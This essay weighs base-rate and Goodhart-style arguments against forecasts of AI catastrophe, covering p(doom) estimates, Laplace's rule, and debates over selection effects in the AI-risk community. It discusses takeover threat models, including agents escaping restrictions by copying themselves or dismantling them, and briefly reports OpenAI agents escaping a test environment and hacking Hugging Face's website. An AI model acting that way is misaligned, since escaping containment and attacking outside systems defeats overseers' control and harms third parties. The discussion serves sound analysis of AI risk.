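# Base-rate and Goodhart-style arguments against forecasts of AI catastrophe

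## What the forecasts say, and the ideas needed to judge them

A doom forecast is a claim, with or without a number, that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Most of the dispute over such forecasts is about whether machines will come to pursue goals that nobody intended, and whether anyone could then stop them. Some critics set aside these technical questions and ask how much trust such a forecast deserves. Two of their arguments are the base-rate argument, which starts from the long run of failed predictions of catastrophe, and the Goodhart-style argument, which starts from how predictions spread when audiences, donors and communities pick out the ones that alarm or persuade them.

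### Some current forecasts

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by claiming "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans run it now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as a private citizen has against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would call it a takeover even if everyone lived, because it would end human self-determination. He put the chance over the three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

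A week later, he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said he was speaking as a private citizen. In the same interview, published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. This last figure is a forecast of capability, since a machine able to overthrow a government might not do so.

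Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, made a different claim in September 2026. He put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. The quoted wording comes from CBS News (2026), *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and the time limit from McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

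At the other end is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, who gave Forlini (2026) the quote in the title *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, is harder to place. After a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic said on television that the human species might not be here in five years, Marcus (2026) told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* not to worry about that scenario. He also wrote that AI already does harm and carries many real risks.

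### What p(doom) leaves unsaid

People who follow this debate often summarize their view as a single number, their p(doom), which is the probability they give to AI causing such a disaster. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several probabilities that go by this name, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die soon after somebody builds a superintelligence. Because people may mean different things by p(doom), comparing their numbers doesn't reliably show how much they agree.

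The date alone can matter a great deal. A hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is a hazard of about 1% a year, since 0.99¹⁰ is roughly 0.9. A hazard of 10% a year for ten years gives a total chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. So Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Christiano's "10%" could differ by a factor of ten in yearly terms. Neither man said that the hazard is constant, and one was talking about the death of everybody, the other about a loss of control.

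Definitions of doom differ just as widely. In 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at about 20%, and the probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. Newspapers reported the 50%. Someone who expects AI to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand people alive could put the probability of extinction near zero. Definitions also change when forecasts are retold. The subheading of Wells's article reads that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim than the sentences Wells quotes. Christiano did, however, tell his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

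Forecasts also depend on how people are expected to respond to the danger. Christiano's 50-50 estimate assumed the fastest possible development; he hoped that governments would slow it down and that the true figure was lower. Other people give a low p(doom) because they think the danger is obvious enough that humanity will slow down in time. Their estimate is similar to LeCun's, but they may largely agree with Christiano about what happens if nobody slows down.

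Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that things they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires many forecasts with dates and clear outcomes. A p(doom) without a date can never be proved wrong, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it.

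The term "p(doom)" began in comments that Tim Tyler, a programmer, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2009 and 2010 while arguing with supporters of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk. He reasoned that the people with the highest estimates of doom are the ones who start organisations to prevent it. Those organisations want to grow, and donors give more when the danger looks larger, so they promote high estimates. He concluded that anyone who wanted the true value should not ask them. He also made a base-rate argument, that the end of the world was probably the most often repeated wrong prediction in history. The term became widely known only in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, and by then worried researchers were using it for their own estimates.

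### Base rates and evidence

A base rate is how often something has happened among comparable past cases, and the set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class. Suppose a city wants to know when its new rail line will open. It can take the outside view and look up how late similar lines opened, or take the inside view and study the plans, contracts and soil reports for this line. The outside view is a good protection against wishful planning, but it cannot account for a feature that no earlier line had.

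The base rate for a forecast of AI catastrophe depends on the reference class chosen. Such a forecast is a prediction of the end of the world, and no prediction of that kind has come true. It is also a warning by specialists about a technology they are building, and a claim about what happens when a more capable group meets a less capable one, and those classes have other base rates. The failed predictions of the end of the world include many false alarms, meaning warnings that no harm followed, but a false alarm may have been reasonable at the time, or people may have heeded it. The record is also subject to an observer selection effect, because nobody would survive to record an extinction, so every surviving record would show none however large the danger had been.

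Bayes' rule describes how a base rate and new evidence combine. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a reference class suggests that one in a hundred warnings of a certain kind comes true, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A finding that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not multiplies those odds by 10, giving 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second finding of the same strength, independent of the first, would make them 100 to 99, or slightly better than even.

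In this formula, the base-rate critic argues for a very low prior, while the Goodhart-style critic disputes the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a gripping argument for catastrophe would appear in 90% of worlds where the danger is real, and also in 80% of worlds where it is not, because people are good at producing such arguments and pass on the best ones. The ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, which raises a prior of 1% only to about 1.1%. Ratios can be multiplied together only when the evidence is independent, so ten researchers who all became worried by reading the same essay do not supply ten separate ratios.

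### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control events. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In their setup, someone cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, so they keep whatever scores above some threshold on a proxy M. For forecasts, let G be how well founded a forecast is and M be how convincing it seems.

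*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. If M is G plus random error, then selecting for high M also selects for large error. Where G and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a forecast that stands four units above average in persuasiveness will on average stand only two above average in merit. An example: the most convincing of a hundred essays on AI risk probably owes some of its force to its author's prose. (Applied to a ranking of estimates, the same mechanism produces what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.)

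This variant justifies only a discount, because the convincing essay is still better founded than the average one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds that the effect depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough that the error distribution has a thicker power-law tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The most persuasive forecasts would then tend to be worse than slightly less persuasive ones. Critics who treat persuasiveness as a bad sign, rather than a weak good one, need something like the heavy-tailed case.

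*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal does not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. The same can happen when people judge forecasts by their detail. An engineer who can describe next month's power failure in detail probably knows the grid, but nobody has seen whether vivid detail indicates knowledge in stories about superintelligence.

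In the *causal* variant of Goodhart's law, someone who relies on a measure intervenes to change it, which breaks its link to what it was meant to measure. A teacher who alters test scores, for example, learns nothing more about the pupils. Similarly, a campaign that persuades researchers to sign a warning, and then cites the number of signatures as evidence of danger, has raised the count without changing the danger.

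In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with their own aims learn what the selector rewards and supply it. For example, a writer who knows that editors prefer forecasts of extinction to forecasts of mere disruption can predict extinction. The definition also covers reassurance, since a company whose investors prefer calm has a reason to publish reassuring forecasts.

### Goodhart's law in the case for AI danger

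Goodhart's law is also a premise in the case *for* AI danger. In that case, the measure is the goal that designers give to an AI, and the selection pressure comes from the AI pursuing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), for instance, presents the law as the effect that magnifies small mistakes in specifying what we want. The mechanism is the same as in the Goodhart-style argument about forecasts, but this premise is about machines, so a person can accept either one and reject the other.

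The premise about machines is hard to test. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and it yields a forecast only if we also assume that AI will become powerful enough to pursue a goal that far. They examine an argument that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, and that an agent with a flawed goal has a reason to take the environment apart for resources, which at the extreme kills the people who depend on it. The argument adds that restrictions will by default fail against a powerful enough agent, which could act through people, copy itself, dismantle the restriction or do something its designers had not foreseen.

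Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a model would need in order to test this argument. It could not take concepts such as "human" and "harm" as given, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. It would have to be possible to dismantle almost everything in the modelled world. Some outcome would have to represent extinction, the agent would need at least one of the ways around its restrictions, and the modellers must have tried to match reality. For a rigorous proof, experts would also have to be able to work out the agent's near-optimal strategies. The real world meets every condition except this last one, while simple games and toy problems meet it but tend to fail the others. Researchers could run experiments instead, but that may require building ever more powerful AI, whose danger is what they are trying to assess. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that existing scientific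 methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists, though they allow that researchers could split the question into smaller parts and study those.

If they are right, the lack of a decisive model is about as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so it is little evidence for either side.

### The two arguments in steps

The base-rate argument has a conclusion about the danger itself:

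1. People have forecast the end of humanity, or a disaster on that scale, many times, and every such forecast whose date has passed has failed.
2. Doom forecasts about AI belong to the same reference class.
3. The base rate in a reference class should set the prior for each new member.
4. The evidence particular to AI does not have a likelihood ratio large enough to lift that prior far.
5. Therefore the probability of an AI catastrophe is low, well below the figures that Christiano and Hubinger give.

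The Goodhart-style argument has a conclusion about evidence:

1. The doom forecasts that reach the public and officials are survivors: readers, donors, editors and communities chose them from a larger number.
2. These people choose largely by how persuasive or alarming a forecast is, or by whether it shows loyalty to the group.
3. Such qualities are at best imperfect proxies for truth, and hard selection on an imperfect proxy weakens its connection with truth or breaks it.
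4. Therefore the prominence and persuasive force of a doom forecast are weak evidence that it is true, and anyone who came to believe it on those grounds should move back towards their prior.

Someone who starts with a high prior probability of catastrophe could accept all four steps of the Goodhart-style argument and still be worried. To conclude that the danger is small, a critic also needs a low prior, and critics usually look to the base-rate argument for one.

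## The argument that predictions of doom have always failed

The base-rate argument often consists of one old fear that now looks silly. Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee, a remark that the blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, cites to show that people really do argue this way. Sarah Guo, who founded the venture capital firm Conviction, told a New York Times conference in late 2024 that "everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world". (Victorians did fear that railway travel would drive passengers mad, which is some way short of the end of the world.)

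Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, told the coffee story in a thread that drew more than 800,000 views. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reprinted much of it and the replies in *AI #45*. Jeffries described how kings shut down coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, Muslim rulers attacked the drink as an intoxicant, and everyone later forgot the fight. He expected AI to go the same way, with children using it without a thought within a decade and predictions of the end times fading as people found out how useful it was. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that somebody could have written the same thread to mock people who worried about crack in the 1980s or the mass marketing of oxycodone.

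We can't learn from the history of coffee whether AI is more like coffee or oxycodone. To draw a conclusion about AI from coffee, a critic has to add the premise that AI is like the technologies that turned out well. LeCun has said something close to this, though he was talking about jobs. Fortune (2026) quoted him as seeing "nothing qualitatively different between the previous technological revolutions and this one". If that were also true of AI's dangers, the coffee example would add little to the argument.

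*Don't Pause AI Research*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, compares fears about AI to four failed prophecies. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s, and S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected three quarters of animal species to disappear by 2000. Colin Campbell, a petroleum geologist, warned in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022 and that war, starvation and possibly human extinction would follow.

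In *Apocalypse A.I.*, Shermer (2017), the publisher of Skeptic magazine, cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". He combined this record with the gradual pace of AI development to conclude that engineers had plenty of time to build in safeguards, not that AI is harmless. His argument therefore depends partly on the pace of AI development, which could speed up without any change in the record of past predictions.

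### Landau-Taylor's lifecycle

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, makes the strongest version of this argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). It is the strongest because he tries to explain why people keep predicting doom and why the predictions keep failing. He finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilization would collapse, but the public hardly noticed.

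The fear took hold after the First World War, when politicians and writers across the West began to believe that ever deadlier weapons would destroy civilization. After the Second World War, people began to expect that a particular technology would do it within their lifetimes. Landau-Taylor goes through nuclear war (by blast, then by fallout, then by nuclear winter), overpopulation, resource exhaustion, pollution, global warming and now AI. When one mechanism fell out of favour, another replaced it, and he suspects many people hold a deeper conviction that industry ought to end the world, whatever the mechanism.

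On his account, every popular scare runs the same course. First, intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if taken to an extreme. Their reasoning is usually sound. Enough global warming would kill everybody, and spreading radioactive cobalt over the entire planet, if anyone could do it, would kill at least everyone outside shelters. At this stage, only other intellectuals pay attention.

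Some experts then vividly describe the disaster arriving within a decade or two, which requires looser assumptions. The careful ones say so and call the description a model or a scenario, which also means that nobody can prove them wrong when the date passes. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the qualifications, and the public learns that respected experts stand behind it. If the disaster hasn't arrived after about twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument or announced that the danger is over.

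Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is to infer "soon" from "possible in principle". In his view, experts support that inference with quantitative models whose inputs are guesses, and without the models the only support left is a shared feeling among well-informed people that the end is near.

He thinks AI fits this closely. Robots have been overthrowing humanity in fiction since the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, so Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer whose work started much of the organized worry about AI, did not have to invent the danger. What he and his successors added was the claim that it is near and that serious people can believe in it. To show how thin the support for "near" is, Landau-Taylor quotes the forecasters' own caveats:

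- Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 report on when transformative AI would arrive, which reasoned from comparisons with biological intelligence, assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse.
- After critics took the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, as a prediction, its authors added a note. 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032.
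- Katja Grace collects researchers' predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive. Landau-Taylor answers that a large pile of predictions about such an event carries no information, and cites the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock in support.
- Yudkowsky refuses to give dates at all.

These examples don't all support Landau-Taylor equally. An unrealistic simplification can make a forecast too late as easily as too early, so we can't tell from Cotra's admission which way to correct hers. The note to *AI 2027* moves the date by five years at most, and its authors were still saying "soon". Some forecasters also now make predictions that are easier to test than those of the cautious intellectuals in Landau-Taylor's story. If development goes as fast as possible and three years pass without a takeover, that outcome will favor a forecast of close to zero over Christiano's coin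 flip by a factor of about two.

In April, Landau-Taylor wrote that it remained to be seen how widely the fear of AI would spread. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and his post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with the 6.1 million views for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Lichtenberg sees nothing obviously new in Coxon's argument and thinks public anger about data centers had made people more receptive to it.

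Landau-Taylor's account would lead us to expect roughly that. But as Lichtenberg also points out, a belief that spreads because people keep hearing it may be true. Even if a new technology were a real danger, warnings about it would probably start as a sound argument about what is possible, then people would add dates that were partly guesses, and the caveats would be gone by the time the warnings reached the Senate. AI's resemblance to the earlier scares is therefore weak evidence, because we would see most of it whether or not the danger was real. We could tell a false scare from a true one only at the last stage, when the predicted disaster fails to arrive, and AI has not reached that stage.

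Landau-Taylor accepts much of this. He says twice that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. He also accepts that technology grows more destructive over time and that we are surely closer to an apocalypse now than in 1918, though he can't tell from this whether to fear one in five years or five hundred. He concludes that because the audience for such stories is so large, nobody should believe one until its argument covers every step, including the claim that the catastrophe will come soon. He adds that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to destroying civilization, but the history of scares can't establish that, and he offers little other support for it. Someone could accept his whole account of past scares and still have a p(doom) of 10%.

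### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, encountered the argument from a single failed scare so often that he wrote an essay about it. He called the version about coffee the "coffeepocalypse". He compares the argument to saying that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

He then tries to repair the argument. People might mean that most technologies turn out fine, but they also use the argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They might mean that the world never ends, but the forecasts about overpopulation and cooling were of mass death, which does happen. He names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as prophecies that came true. (A commenter on Astral Codex Ten said a sceptical acquaintance would object that nobody had predicted these far enough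 ahead.) Even the coffee example is weak, because people organizing in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution, as kings had feared.

Alexander then notices that his own side argues this way too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had thought this a useful warning against ruling out superintelligence, but on reflection he sees that it has the same form as the coffee argument. Both argue that because experts once wrongly called something impossible, they may be wrong this time too. Such an example refutes only people who claim complete certainty, and few do. Someone who expects to lose the lottery, for instance, shouldn't change their mind after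 hearing that somebody else won it.

A single story might still appeal to a heuristic by reminding listeners of many others. Alexander's main point is that relying on a heuristic requires counting the cases for and against it. People panicked needlessly over marijuana and violent video games, but they worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Anyone dismissing AI risk as another panic would have to show that panics are more common than neglected dangers. Russell would likewise have to show that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong, although they were right about perpetual motion machines. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this counting and that it may be impossible in principle. marcel2, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology, and none of them knew of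 one.

How the example was found also matters. An advocate who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whether a tenth or nine tenths of all alarms are false, so the example is almost no evidence of how common false alarms are. A case drawn at random would be slightly better evidence.

This defeats LeCun and Guo's comparisons, and also Russell's Rutherford story if he means it as more than a caution against certainty. It also weakens Reason's list. Two of the four prophecies, Ehrlich's and Ripley's, were not about human extinction. If the list includes lesser disasters, it should also include the warnings of lesser disasters that came true.

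Shermer's statistic is harder to dismiss. If "apocalyptic" means the end of humanity or of civilization, we don't need a dataset to know that no apocalyptic prediction has come true. Alexander's only response to this version is that his opponents' examples don't fit it. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but it doesn't refute the induction from past failures.

Landau-Taylor's argument also survives, since he gives a reason to expect false alarms and doesn't rely on just one. But Alexander's demand for counts still partly applies to him. All of Landau-Taylor's finished cases are scares that, by his account, became popular and then came to nothing. To show that this pattern distinguishes false warnings from true ones, he would also need to check whether warnings that proved right spread differently.

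Alexander's readers suggested narrower rules. One proposed that most threats don't materialize when the people warning of them stand to gain from being believed. Another thought the argument was really about experts who make long-range predictions, especially catastrophic ones. Both rules are better than the coffee example because they identify something AI forecasts might share with the failed predictions, but again nobody in the discussion had counts to support them.

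### The induction with numbers

Suppose we accept Shermer's zero. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what a run like this implies about the next case. Assume that every warning of some kind has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that the outcomes are independent once we fix *p*. Assume also that before looking at any cases we consider all values of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Having seen those failures, we weight each value of *p* by that quantity and take the average, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

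∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

The table gives the result for several values of *n*. The last two columns show the likelihood ratio that evidence specific to AI would need in order to raise that starting probability to 10% or 50%.

| Failed warnings | Chance for the next one | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.3 | 21 |
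| 100 | 1.0% | 11 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 111 | 1,001 |

Landau-Taylor describes roughly eight popular scares before AI, if we count blast, fallout and nuclear winter separately. With eight failures, Laplace's rule gives 10%, the bottom of the range that Hubinger gave for human extinction within a decade. A hundred failures would lower the estimate enough that returning to 10% would take fairly strong evidence about AI, and reaching Christiano's 50% would take very strong evidence. So a record that long would be substantial evidence against the higher forecasts, provided that the hundred cases are comparable.

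A record of failed predictions can't bring the estimated risk close to zero. The estimate falls only in proportion to the number of failures, so getting it down to one in a million would take about a million of them. A critic could raise the count by including every religious prediction of the Last Judgment, but would then have to argue that these are the same kind of case as an AI researcher's forecast. The cases also overlap. Predictions of doom from blast, fallout and nuclear winter all depended on a nuclear war that did not happen, so they count as fewer than three independent failures.

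Even when each warning is unlikely to come true, the chance that at least one will grows with the number of warnings. Under the same assumptions, the probability that none of the next *m* warnings comes true is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After twenty failures, the chance that at least one of the next twenty comes true is 20/41, or about 49%.

The assumption of a constant *p* is a bigger problem. Landau-Taylor himself says that technology's destructive power keeps growing. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post that calls the doomsday-prophet argument technically valid but weak, makes the same point with an image from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. The "blast radius" of technology has grown from the club to gunpowder to nuclear arsenals, and an induction no worse than Shermer's implies that it will one day cover the whole earth. If *p* has risen over time, failed predictions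 from the 1930s are weaker evidence about the 2020s than the formula assumes.

A critic can fairly object that Laplace's starting point is generous to prophets, because it gives the first warning a 50% chance. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives a lower probability of 1/(2*n* + 2), which is 2.4% after twenty failures and 0.5% after a hundred. A critic who started out thinking such disasters extremely unlikely would get a still lower number, but mainly because of that initial opinion rather than the record. Getting Shermer's zero as a probability would require treating the observed frequency as the true chance, and by that method a single failed prophecy would already have proved that no prophecy could succeed.

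Landau-Taylor's theory doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely either. If people forecast doom whether or not there is a danger, their forecasts aren't evidence, but the prior probability of catastrophe stays the same.

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise, and remarked that anyone who understands why the sun rises can be far more confident than a count of past mornings would justify. To be that confident about AI, a critic would need a comparable understanding of why the disaster will not happen. LeCun's claim that AI is no different in kind from earlier technologies would provide this if it were true of the dangers, and so would Shermer's claim that engineers have time to build in safeguards. But both claims are about AI, so a critic has to defend them with evidence about AI.

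## The argument that doom forecasts are selected for persuasion and loyalty

Most people know the case for AI danger only through arguments that others chose to pass on. According to the social form of the Goodhart-style argument, a forecast can gain supporters without being any better founded if people repeat it because it convinces them, frightens them or shows whose side they are on.

Coxon's resignation post shows how this might happen, though it is hard to be sure that it did. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that the post was vague. Coxon named no project to shut down, published no emails and proposed no law, yet the post spread further than earlier warnings. Forlini thinks Coxon's confident tone and Hubinger's quick agreement helped. Another likely cause, according to Forlini, was that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped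 from a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers who took the warning more seriously because of the hack were responding to evidence.

### Trammell's filter

The economist Philip Trammell described how a group can come to agree on a false claim even if everyone in it reasons honestly. The LessWrong post *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his account at length.

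Someone hears an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money or that Sikhism is true, and listens to a first round of arguments. The arguments seem as compelling as their real strength plus a random error. Unimpressed listeners leave, while the rest stay and raise their remaining doubts, which an advocate answers with a second round. After several rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments may believe the claim, because only those impressed by the shallow arguments stayed to hear the deeper ones.

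Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of five rounds of argument for a claim. Each round persuades half of its listeners, whether or not the claim is true, and the rest leave. The group shrinks to 500 after the first round, then 250, 125, about 62 and finally about 31, all of whom believe the claim.

The believers will feel even more secure if the argument is a long chain of plausible steps. Twenty steps that each convince 84% of listeners also leave about 31 believers out of 1,000 people, because 0.84²⁰ is about 0.03. Each of the other 969 rejected a step that 84% of the people who considered it accept. The believers can therefore truthfully tell every sceptic that most people who considered her objection disagree with her, even if the claim is false. Trammell argues that if we picked people at random and made them hear out the whole case, most would not be convinced.

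The number of believers is still some evidence. If truth raised each round's success rate from 50% to 60%, the same five rounds would leave 1,000 × 0.6⁵, or about 78 people, which is 2.5 times as many. Their unanimity adds no evidence, because the group would be unanimous whether it had 31 members or 78.

We can't learn anything from the number, though, without knowing how many people heard the first round and how persuasive the rounds would have been if the claim were false. A false claim might also persuade 60% of people in each round if its writers were unusually good. Nobody has a good estimate of either quantity for AI risk.

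A reader of *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* pointed out that, under the model, if the last believers reached their view through random errors, one more sound objection should change many of their minds. Yet we usually expect people with unusual convictions to be especially hard to persuade. The reader suspects that groups with a shared false belief form mainly through systematic biases. If so, the problem is worse than Trammell's arithmetic implies, because people who share a bias tend to make the same errors rather than independent ones.

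1a3orn, whose comments Noosphere89 reposted, adds that a bad early argument can protect a belief. Scammers who write that they are from Nigeria put off everyone who would have seen through them later. Similarly, a movement whose opening claims or rude leaders drive critics away will face fewer refutations of its other beliefs, even if nobody in it planned this.

Another LessWrong user, Raemon, was slow to accept the case for AI risk for fear of being talked into something false by clever people. Reading the critics over about four years weakened that fear, because many of them didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 accepts this as some evidence. But people who leave after the first round of arguments will criticize the fifth poorly whether or not the claim is true, so bad criticism is weaker evidence than it seems to someone who has heard all five.

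### Sempere's discount

In 2023 Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, used the same idea to explain why he felt uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had spent comparable effort looking for arguments that it isn't.

One of his fellow forecasters compared this to religious apologetics. Christian apologists, like libertarians and Marxists, often sincerely feel that they have answered every common objection and that their opponents haven't heard the answers. Since there are more full-time apologists than full-time critics of apologetics, a fair-minded newcomer will find that the available arguments favor belief. The forecaster also recalled that defenders of evolution had similar collections of replies to creationists, and they were right.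 The conclusion of a one-sided literature can therefore be true, but the fact that its side wins most of the arguments is poor evidence for it.

Comparing the published cases for and against AI risk can mislead because it leaves out critics who never wrote anything. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million will probably work on something else. If asked for their reasons when they leave, they might give weak ones that the community could easily rebut, even though they might have developed much better ones after years of work. The best sceptical case may therefore not exist yet, and we can't estimate its strength from the existing ones.

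Sempere also distrusted the social setting. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often raise their estimates of AI risk. He thought that separating people from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt all sorts of beliefs, true or not, and he had been disturbed to see how well it worked at a rationality camp for young people. (Moving to the Bay Area also brings people closer to the companies building AI, so some of them may simply have learned more.)

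After considering these arguments, Sempere's own estimate was about 10%. He thought 70% or 80% for a catastrophe within our lifetimes was "probably just incorrect", and he had recently met someone who gave 96% by 2070. So he used the argument mainly against near-certainty. His criticism would apply much less to Hubinger's "more than 10%", although that estimate covered a single decade.

It's hard to say how large the discount for selection should be. Going from 80% to 10% changes the odds from 4 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against, a factor of 36. Sempere doesn't try to justify a factor like that from selection alone, and he had other reasons for doubt, such as long chains of reasoning that use vague concepts. He also admits that he may have made it impossible for other people's arguments about AI to change his mind. Someone who discounts every argument for danger because the community is good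 at producing arguments would also discount a correct one.

### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), replied to Sempere at length. He thought selection effects were real but minor. Every widespread claim, he argued, faces some selection unrelated to truth. For instance, people probably assert twelve-syllable sentences slightly less often than eleven-syllable ones, but this doesn't stop anyone from judging whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When both sides have been arguing for decades, he said, selection usually means a reader has to spend a few more minutes searching for the other side's best points.

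Bensinger also argued that unequal effort matters less as a debate gets older. If one side works ten times as hard, that could badly distort the first ten arguments, but by the thousandth, few important considerations remain undiscovered. This is a good reply if the sceptics' effort has been serious. But Bensinger described much of it as shallow, the kind of argument people make to win an office conversation or write an editorial. Sempere's colleague had made almost the same observation to explain why the best sceptical case might be missing.

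Sempere replied that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say that he was wrong. Bensinger answered that we can't judge whether to discount a claim by counting how often an organisation makes it, since an organisation that had discovered a real danger would also talk about it constantly. A critic needs to explain why these particular people would have come to believe in the danger even if it weren't there.

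Money is the obvious incentive for pessimistic forecasts, but Bensinger thinks MIRI's history counts against this explanation. The institute was founded to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Within a few years its founder, Yudkowsky, decided that such AI would be dangerous, although his friends and funders were enthusiastic about technology at the time. Peter Thiel, the institute's first large donor, stopped giving after he concluded that its staff were too gloomy. Bensinger doubts that pessimism has brought MIRI more money than optimism would have, and his impression from inside the institute was that it understated its worries more often than it exaggerated them.

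If this history is right, it is a serious problem for Tyler's old suggestion that such organisations promote high estimates to raise money. The history explains much less about who joined MIRI later. Once an institute is known for expecting disaster, people who think disaster is unlikely won't apply, which is enough to produce the filtering Trammell describes without any further motive.

### Badges and exaggeration

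Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that estimates can also depart from the evidence because stating a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment in the AI safety community. They expect selection effects among other experts, including AI researchers and forecasters. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who believes that can easily imagine it going terribly wrong. Forecasters overlap with effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk high priority, and worry about such risks may have drawn some of them to forecasting.

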